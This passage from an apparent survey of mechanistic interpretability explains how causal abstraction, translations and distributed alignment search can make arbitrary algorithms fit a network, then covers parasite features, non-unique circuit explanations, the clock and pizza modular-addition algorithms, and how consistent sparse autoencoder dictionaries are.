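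A translation is a re-description that loses nothing, an invertible function from the old variables to new ones. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a second circuit, M*:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if the two pairs have the same relation, otherwise 0

C = D₂

M* computes the answer from the four objects in a single step, D₂. It also compares the first pair, in D₁, but doesn't use the result. To translate M* into M, we set B₁ equal to D₁, and set B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This works because the answer is 1 exactly when the two comparisons agree, so the answer and the first comparison together determine the second.

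Setting B₁ to 0 in M on the input (1,1,0,0) gives B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. Setting D₁ to 0 in M*, the obvious counterpart, does not do the same.

| What we do to M* | D₁ | D₂ | Reads as B₁ | Reads as B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set D₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set D₁ to 0 and replace D₂'s mechanism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting only D₁ leaves C unchanged and changes B₂, which we wanted to leave alone. This happens because D₂'s mechanism also compares A₁ with A₂. To get the right result, we have to replace D₁'s mechanism with the constant 0 and D₂'s with a function that depends only on A₃ and A₄ and gives 1 when they differ. If we had already set B₂ to 1, we would have to replace D₂'s mechanism with a constant instead. These operations are more complicated than hard interventions, but they combine in the same way. We can perform them in either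 order, and changing one variable of M doesn't affect the other.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation by combining translation with constructive abstraction. An algorithm H is an abstraction under translation of a system L, relative to a class of permitted translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of the model produced by applying some translation in that class to L. L implements H if this holds for a suitable class.

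Whether M* implements M depends on what counts as "suitable". If C contains only re-descriptions of one variable at a time, M* does not implement M. If C also contains functions that mix D₁ with D₂, M* does implement M, although many people would hesitate to describe M* as comparing two comparisons.

### Searching for a translation

Researchers usually look for translations with a method called distributed alignment search. They leave the network's weights fixed, choose a layer, and decide how many translated coordinates each variable of the algorithm will get. They then train the translation on pairs of inputs, a base and a source. To test B₁, they translate the activations for both inputs, copy B₁'s coordinates from the source into the base, translate back and let the rest of the network run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions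 on neural networks*, give a formula for the new activation, which in slightly simpler notation is

h′ = T⁻¹((I − D)·T(h_base) + D·T(h_source)).

T is the translation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix that keeps B₁'s coordinates and sets the others to zero.

Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the correct output. For example, if both pairs match in the base and only the second pair matches in the source, then copying B₁ from the source should change the output from yes to no. Training adjusts T to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of new base-source pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

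Choosing C then means choosing which functions T may be. Most studies have allowed only rotations, or at most invertible linear functions. The definition doesn't require this restriction, and one might expect a more flexible T to make the search more thorough.

### With no limit on translations

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a search with unlimited flexibility always succeeds. They make five assumptions:

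1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
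5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction under translation of the network if C contains all invertible functions and interventions use only values that arise from other inputs. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. The third assumption can fail in theory because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to produce every word, but this seems rare in practice.

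The proof is easier to follow with M as the algorithm. The network produces countably many activations, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose a translation in which each coordinate takes a different value for each of those activations. Any one coordinate then identifies the input. If we assign a coordinate to B₁, we can read B₁ from it by looking up the input and checking whether its first two objects match.

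Next we copy that coordinate from a source into a base. One coordinate now identifies the source and the rest identify the base, a mixture that no input produces. Nothing so far determines which activation this mixture translates back to, so we are free to choose. M determines the correct output after the swap, and we pick an unused activation that makes the network produce that output. We never run out, because there are countably many mixtures and uncountably many suitable activations.

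The translation in this proof is a lookup table that we filled with the algorithm's answers, much as Putnam fitted his labels to the rock. The theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument in one respect, because the match holds even under interventions. It holds because the translation also determines which physical change counts as setting B₁ to 0.

The theorem is weaker in another respect, because the network must already solve the task. This makes it similar to Putnam's more modest claim about systems with the right outward behaviour. Chalmers supported that claim by adding an input recorder to the system. A network that satisfies the second assumption doesn't need one added, because each of its layers already records the input.

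### Translations of untrained networks

Such a lookup table could exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what distributed alignment search finds when T is more flexible. Their first network had three layers of 16 units and solved the same-or-different task almost perfectly, with four numbers describing each object. They compared three kinds of translation: the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are, so the method searches only for the best groups of them; linear translations, which were rotations or reflections; and an invertible neural network, which can also bend the space.

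The identity generally did worst. Linear translations found B₁ and B₂ in the early layers, but their IIA fell substantially at the third, as previous researchers had also found. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so the fall under linear translations may not show where the network stores the two comparisons.

They then searched an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible translation reached over 80 percent IIA. The theorem doesn't cover this network, because the fifth assumption is false of it. Since a network that can't do the task can hardly contain an algorithm for doing it, most of the competence must have come from training the translation.

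The result was more extreme in language models. The task, indirect object identification, is to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one inner variable that records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues searched for this algorithm in the openly available Pythia models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With reversible translations, IIA was nearly perfect at every size when the weights were random. It was somewhat lower in the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

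Sutter and colleagues tested saved copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model from different points in its training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A reversible translation with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training began. Translations with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear translations came close to that only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

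Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the linear translations captured the real algorithm, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. They also found that the IIA of linear translations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even linear translations may learn part of the task themselves.

None of the three kinds of translation worked for one alternative algorithm for the same-or-different task. The algorithm's only inner variable is a copy of the first object, and everything else happens in one step. IIA stayed near 50 percent, about what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues found that the trained network's activations do seem to identify the first object, so they blame the limited capacity of their reversible network. If they are right, the failure reflects the limits of the search more than the properties of the trained network, and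 it shows that researchers may be unable to find a translation even when the theorem guarantees that one exists.

### Allowing only linear translations

The most common reply is to limit C to linear functions. The proof then fails, because a linear translation can't assign activations to mixtures one at a time. Its values on d linearly independent activations, where d is the number of dimensions, determine its values on all the others.

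There is independent evidence for linear encoding, without which restricting C to avoid an unwelcome theorem would be ad hoc. Geiger and colleagues cite studies that used linear methods to locate variables in tasks including arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and board games. There is also reason to expect linear encoding, because a layer begins by taking weighted sums and can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. Researchers first found a non-linear representation of the board in a network trained to play Othello, but later work questioned whether it was non-linear.

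Other results are evidence against linearity. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols learn "onion representations", in which a vector's direction identifies the symbol and its length gives the position in the sequence, so no linear function can separate the contents of one position from those of another. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering a model's activations in a straight line produced predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve on which the activations lie kept the predictions closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, such curves correspond to curves in the model's behaviour.

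The circles and curves are a milder problem for this reply than the onions. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear translation can isolate that plane and swap both of its coordinates at once, but it can't give the angle its own coordinate. These findings refute the idea that each variable has a single direction, but they are compatible with each variable having its own linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model whose representation is non-linear in the stricter sense of lacking such a subspace.

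Even if all the variables we care about have linear representations, linear translations can still find variables that the network doesn't use, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly, writing "the key is" and "the keys are". We add one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour can't change, and the subject's gender still has no influence on whether the verb is singular or plural.

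Let g be the new neuron's value and n the activation along the direction that controls the verb, which is plural when n is above zero. "The man" gives g = −1 and n = −0.5, and "the woman" gives g = 1 and n = −0.5. We can change to the coordinates u = g + n and w = g − n, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation combined with a reflection and a change of scale.

| | g | n | u | w | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
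| "The man" (base) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | singular |
| "The woman" (source) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | singular |
| Base with u from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | plural |

Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's makes the verb plural. The model has no mechanism by which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, but this result makes u look like a variable in one. The translation has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. *Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature and proves that an invertible linear translation can always create one if two such directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

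No extra neuron is needed in practice. The team found a parasite feature linking gender to verb number in an ordinary Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates. This combination is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

Their second case is one a researcher might have believed. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a natural guess is that it has a variable for carrying the one. Copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible translation found it with high intervention accuracy. The team then removed the two dimensions involved. Accuracy on the sums was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the intact model and about the same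 when they removed two dimensions at random. This is strong evidence that the model hardly used the supposed carry, but the team cautions that it is not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Restricting translations to linear ones is still useful because it rules out the lookup table, and a further experiment can expose the kind of error that remains. But under this restriction, high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for having found one of the network's variables.

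### Keeping to natural activations

Every swap in the theorem's proof creates an activation that no input produces, so one could object that the interventions are unnatural. Some philosophers would restrict implementation to natural groupings of physical states. Others, like Shagrir with his voltage device, would appeal to what the states represent. Geiger and colleagues point out that the strange translations provide perfect control, so a theory that judges explanations only by the control they provide cannot by itself justify either restriction.

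Grant and colleagues study a more measurable form of the objection, namely how far an intervention moves a network's activations from those it normally has. Even a simple intervention can move them outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc. Combining the first coordinate of a point on its right edge with the second coordinate of a point on its top edge gives a point outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions.

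Some departures are harmless, because the later layers respond in the same way. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a toy network in which adding the average difference between two classes to an activation changes its classification as intended. In one of the two cases, however, the change happens only through a unit that is zero on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count this as a success.

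They address this by adding a penalty to the search. For each swap, they average natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the intended values, then penalise the swapped activations' distance from that average. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. They don't claim that this removes every hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful.

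The theorem also holds if we require every swap to produce an activation close to a natural one. Suppose a swap should give B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. Some ordinary input has those values, and since the network solves the task, its activation leads to the correct output. If the network's later layers are continuous, all activations within some small distance of it also lead to that output. Uncountably many of these are unused, and we can build the lookup table from them. The table would be just as arbitrary, even though every swap would produce an activation close to a natural one. Parasite features can also pass this test. The model really uses the direction that controls the verb, so a swap may produce an activation that is normal for other sentences.

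### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence and are inclined to count abstraction under translation as implementation whatever C contains, and to deny that every implementation explains what a system does. On this view, M* does implement M, and our reluctance to say so comes from our standards for good explanations. They find it hard to imagine what more we could ask of a causal explanation of a single, fully specified behaviour of one unchanging system. We usually want more because we care about untried inputs and how the system will behave after further training. The Pythia experiments gave some hint of this, since the learned translations failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

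They even suggest reading the proof constructively, as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm we like. This seems too generous, because to follow the recipe we would need to know the algorithm's answer for every swap and the network's output for every activation we use. We could then control the network, but we would learn nothing about it that we hadn't needed to know beforehand. Sutter and colleagues call unrestricted causal abstraction vacuous for much the same reason. Both groups accept the mathematics and agree that something beyond it must determine which translations are informative. They now disagree mainly about whether to call the mathematical relation alone "implementation".

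Morrison proposes replacing the definition altogether with one based on how quickly a network learns other tasks. If a network computes 2x + 2 by doubling first, it can learn 4x + 2 by changing one step, but 4x + 4 requires changing two. If it adds first, 4x + 4 is easier to learn, because changing one step turns 2(x + 1) into 4(x + 1). Morrison trained two small networks on 2x + 2 from different random starting points, then retrained them on six other functions. One network learned functions like 4x + 4 faster, and the other learned functions like 4x + 2 faster.

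This separates two procedures that causal abstraction treats as one, but Morrison acknowledges that it also makes the algorithm a network implements depend on its learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights could then implement different algorithms because we plan to train them differently, which is hard to accept if the question is what the network is doing now.

The papers from 2026 mostly accept the theorem and try to work around it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) concedes that its measure doesn't exclude contrived translations and lists three partial safeguards: using separate groups of variables, penalising translations that assume away causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The theorem's lookup table passes at least the first and third, since its groups are separate and it gives correct results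 for combined swaps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) regards causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation and calls for further theory to accompany it.

Researchers can still use interventions to tell networks apart when they fix the parts in advance and allow no translation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached perfect accuracy. They counted a set of hidden units as carrying the running answer if swapping those units' values changed the output correctly at least nine times in ten. The smallest such set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences between networks with the same behaviour are objective, but they are relative to a list of parts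 that the researchers chose beforehand.

The choice of C therefore determines how many descriptions of a network are true. Suppose C is wide enough to include the translation between M and M*. One researcher may then report that a network compares the results of the two comparisons, and another that it computes the answer in one step. Both can be right, and it is not obvious that they disagree.

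## When two faithful explanations are rivals

Two explanations of the same network can differ without contradicting each other, so we need to know whether they conflict before asking which is right. We can check by comparing their predictions about interventions on the network's internal parts.

Two faithful explanations are sometimes the same account in different terms. To test this, we check whether a fixed rule converts one into the other so that both predict the same result for every intervention. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout is one such rule. We must write the rule using only the two explanations, because if we could also look up the network's activations, the lookup table from the previous section would make almost any two accounts equivalent.

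Two faithful explanations sometimes describe the network at different levels of detail. We can then derive the less detailed one from the other by merging some values or leaving out some steps, and the more detailed one makes extra predictions. For example, the AND and OR readings of Shagrir's voltage device both follow from its three-valued table, but we couldn't work out the table from either reading. Since the same table implies both readings, they can't contradict each other, although neither follows from the other.

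True rivals predict different results for some intervention that both describe in the same way, such as setting a particular neuron to zero, so at least one of them is wrong. The circuits M and M* from the previous section become rivals once we add claims about location. Suppose one researcher thinks that a first neuron holds B₁ and a second holds B₂, while another thinks that the same two neurons hold D₁ and D₂. For the input (1,1,0,0), setting the first neuron to 0 should change the answer if M is right and leave it unchanged if M* is right. Without the claims about location, we can convert either circuit into the other, so they are the same account.

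If two explanations predict different results for some intervention on a neural network, researchers can run it, so both explanations can remain viable only until someone finds such an intervention. It is harder to tell whether two explanations conflict when one doesn't mention some part of the network. The answer often depends on whether we read the omission as a prediction that the part has no effect or as no prediction at all.

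### A hard case from physics

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics as theories that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v. The Lagrangian version starts from the quantity

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

and picks out the path for which the total of L over time is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave it almost unchanged. The Hamiltonian version replaces velocity with momentum, p, and starts from

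H = p²/2m + ½kx²,

which gives the rates at which x and p are changing at each moment.

The rule p = mv converts one version into the other, and both give the mass an acceleration of −kx/m. Interventions also match, since a push that increases the velocity increases the momentum in proportion. By the test above, the two versions are the same explanation in different terms. But one explains the motion by a property of the whole path and the other by what happens from moment to moment, and someone who thinks nature can work in only one of these ways will find the test too lenient. The leniency seems acceptable for neural networks, because the question there is what the parts do, and a difference that no intervention on any part could reveal is hard to count as a difference in what they do.

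### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability ever single out one explanation. They borrowed the statistical term "identifiable", which describes a quantity that the evidence and stated assumptions determine uniquely. For them, an explanation specifies *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network each step happens. Researchers look for these in either order.

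In the where-then-what strategy, researchers first find a circuit that by itself reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what each neuron in it does. In the what-then-where strategy, they first propose an algorithm, then search for neurons that behave like its variables, using interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how well they match.

Large networks have too many possible circuits to check, so Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when its two inputs differ. For the where-then-what strategy, they tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed, layer by layer, every logic gate that fitted a neuron's values. The circuits had an average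 of 535.8 complete and consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. This total leaves out readings in which a gate occupies more than one neuron. It also ignores differences that come from swapping 0 and 1.

For the what-then-where strategy, they listed the 56 ways of writing XOR with AND, OR and NOT in a formula at most three steps deep. They tried only two of these formulas on this network, but found 159 perfect minimal mappings from formula to neurons, including some for each of the two.

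They repeated the searches on many networks of different sizes.

| | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit readings | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the team skipped circuits that used most of the network.

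Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. Adding a fifth and sixth gate made no significant difference. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. More thorough training made little difference. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

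### How many of them conflict

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where they place it. This definition is much broader than one that requires the explanations to predict different results for some intervention. They published all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network, so we can check how the readings differ.

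The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer. Call those in the second hidden layer P and Q. Méloux and colleagues list boundaries between 0 and 1 that show P and Q each have three distinct levels.

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | middle | middle | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | low | high | 1 |
| Both 1 | high | low | 0 |

In some readings, the line for Q falls between low and middle, so Q is 0 only when both inputs are 1. In others, it falls between middle and high, so Q already gives the final answer. As with the voltage device, both descriptions follow from the table, and they don't conflict.

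Other readings use the same lines and differ only in the gates. If we draw the lines for P and Q between low and middle, the output neuron could be computing "not P" or "Q and not P". These agree on every input, because P and Q are never both low. But we can force both to be low. The output should then be 1 if the neuron computes "not P", and 0 if it computes "Q and not P". These readings are therefore rivals, and this experiment would decide between them.

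The 24 readings differ only in where a line is drawn or in which gate is chosen from gates that differ only on combinations no input produces. Many are therefore compatible, and the others imply different results for experiments that would be easy to do.

Four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings to this network. One amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "not (both or neither)". These two use the same neurons with opposite labels, so they are the same explanation in different words. However, "not both, and at least one" has two mappings, which place "at least one" in different neurons. Both have perfect IIA, so swapping the value of either neuron alone changes the output whenever the formula predicts a change. The mappings conflict only if each implies that the other's neuron does nothing, and in that case both are wrong. The remaining two formulas use both neurons at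 once.

The large totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations conflict. They still support Méloux and colleagues' main finding, that several explanations can pass the usual tests, because some of those explanations are true rivals that the tests never compared.

### Two pathways that each suffice

A perfect circuit shows that one part of the network can do the task alone, and this can be true of all 85 overlapping circuits at once. Researchers usually also want to know which part performs the task when the whole network is running.

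*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to its simplest form. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results suggesting that it responded to the people's emotions, because they did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. The paper argues that interpretability also has a deeper problem that better statistics alone can't fix.

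In its example, an input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is "A or B", so Y always equals X. The candidate circuits are the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To test a circuit, we set every internal node outside it to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three always output X, as the full network does, so we can't choose among them by comparing outputs.

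Preferring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any reason to prefer {A} applies equally to {B}.

Interventions on single nodes do distinguish the three circuits. The next table shows the network's output and each circuit's prediction, which assumes that changing a node outside that circuit has no effect.

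| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only {A, B} is right every time. Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have if X were 1, so the swaps used to measure IIA include this intervention. Ablation alone would have been misleading, because someone who set A to 0, then restored A and set B to 0, would see no change either time and might conclude that neither matters. The same mistake is possible with language models, which can compensate for a missing part. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect.

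The case for {A, B} depends on reading a circuit as a claim that nothing outside it contributes to the output. If {A} means only that A is enough to produce the output, then {A} and {B} are both true, and {A, B} is a fuller account that implies them. Both readings are legitimate, but a researcher who writes about "the circuit" for a task usually means the first, despite usually having tested only whether the circuit is enough to produce the output.

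*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this problem, overdetermination, from underspecification, in which too many explanations fit because the researcher allows too many kinds. Restricting the permitted explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. If some permitted explanation is exactly right, adding interventions to the test can remove perfect explanations but never add any. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that remains, such as "either pathway suffices", instead of picking one.

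In the example, we knew where to intervene because we could see both pathways. Backup pathways in a large network may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose them is an open problem, according to the paper.

### Whether the counts carry over to large models

Méloux and colleagues also studied a somewhat larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its first part, with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, was too large to search, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. The whole network has at least as many if its first part contains a valid circuit, because that circuit can be combined with any of the 3,209. This condition is easy to meet, since the entire first part counts as a circuit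 under their definition.

The experiment shows that a larger network on a more natural task can still have thousands of circuits. It gives little evidence about whether those circuits are rivals, and the part of the network the team searched was no larger than their toy networks.

In the toy networks, the number of explanations rose steeply with size but fell as a network took on more tasks. Language models are enormous, but they also perform a great many tasks, which may leave them less spare capacity for each. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large model to see which effect is stronger. The particular counts probably don't apply to language models, but the reasoning about A and B does, because it doesn't depend on size. Wherever either of two pathways is enough on its own, a test that only compares outputs can't show that the network uses both.

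### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have sometimes told rival algorithms apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, so the total starts again from 0 on reaching 59, as hours start again after 12. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points around a circle. There are at least two ways to add with such a circle, and they are easiest to see on a clock face.

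The "clock" algorithm adds angles. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three o'clock is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock. Adding two angles using their coordinates requires multiplying the coordinates of one by those of the other.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve, at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives one o'clock. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to one o'clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is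 the centre itself.

A network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms predict these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, unless the extra factor in the pizza formula, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is zero. On the clock face, this distance is about 0.97 for 6 and 7 but 0.26 for 10 and 3. The pizza algorithm's score for the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are, unlike the clock algorithm's.

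Zhong and colleagues compared two networks. One had ordinary attention, the transformer mechanism that sets how strongly each position in the input influences the others. In the other, they held these strengths constant, which removes an easy way to multiply. Both networks solved the task but differed on two measures.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly a score responds to small changes in each input's vector | 99.37% | 33.36% |
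| Distance irrelevance: how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |

A network that uses the pizza algorithm should show high symmetry and low distance irrelevance, and the network with constant attention does. Trained networks use several circles with different spacings, so Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula then explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. That network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other, where the pizza algorithm should fail. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

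They also gradually varied the strength of attention and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock, though some networks may combine the two. Only about a third of their one-layer networks had clearly circular representations, and they left the rest largely unexplained.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the result. They examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to the neurons just after attention and grouping neurons that used the same circle. If the ordinary network added angles, these values should lie around the edge of a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and looked almost the same as in the constant-attention network. The team then trained 703 networks of each kind and found that neurons in both tended to respond most strongly when the network's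 two inputs were close together. Neither of the earlier measures always distinguished the two kinds. The team concludes that both run the same algorithm and that the clock doesn't occur naturally.

That conclusion looks too strong. In the comparison by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, gradient symmetricity still differs greatly between the two kinds of network. They also report that some neurons in the ordinary networks respond partly to the sum a + b, as the clock algorithm would require, because attention supplies a weak form of multiplication. Their evidence fits a network that mostly takes midpoints and does a little angle addition, which is close to the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected.

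An overlapping team had already tried to reconcile the algorithms differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it, and adding the scores from several circles singles out one. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

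McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Their account is less detailed than either algorithm and follows from both. It can be correct without settling the dispute, because it doesn't specify whether a network combines two numbers on a circle by adding angles or by taking a midpoint. Those two claims are still rivals, and researchers on both sides are testing them by looking inside the networks.

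### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms could only begin once someone had written both down. Nobody has a candidate algorithm for most of what language models do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

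Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. The resulting score, "congruity", is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer and near 1 if it is closer only about half the time, in which case the two networks are indistinguishable by this test.

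Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure can therefore detect a broad resemblance between procedures that differ in detail.

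They then turned to the name-completion task from the previous section. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for it in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this pattern holds, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

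The method doesn't choose between rival explanations of a single network, and it requires the researcher to fix a level of detail in advance. It also depends on starting with the right circuit. In the network where A and B both copy X, someone who took {A} to be the circuit would assume they could alter B. If they set B to 1, their supposed variant would output 1 for every input.

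## How much sparse dictionaries disagree

Researchers can train an SAE twice on the same language model activations and check whether they get the same dictionary. The usual experiment changes only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Others change the dictionary's size or the rule that keeps it sparse. Nobody can list every decomposition of a language model's activations the way Méloux and colleagues did for the circuits of a tiny network.

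### Matching latents

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their latents first. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Random directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero. Most studies count two latents as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

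A cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above chance but still lenient. In the coloured-shapes example, "red" is the direction (1,0) and "red square" is (1,1)/√2, so their cosine is 0.707. They count as the same feature at that threshold but not at 0.75.

The measured overlap can also depend on how we pair latents. Suppose one dictionary has latents for "red" and "red square", and another has "red" and "French". If we match each latent to its nearest neighbour, both latents in the first dictionary match "red" in the second, so both count as shared. One-to-one matching instead chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. It pairs "red" with "red" and leaves "red square" with "French", so only half the latents count as shared.

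This choice has made little difference with real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of common latents either way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods matched nearly identical sets of latents.

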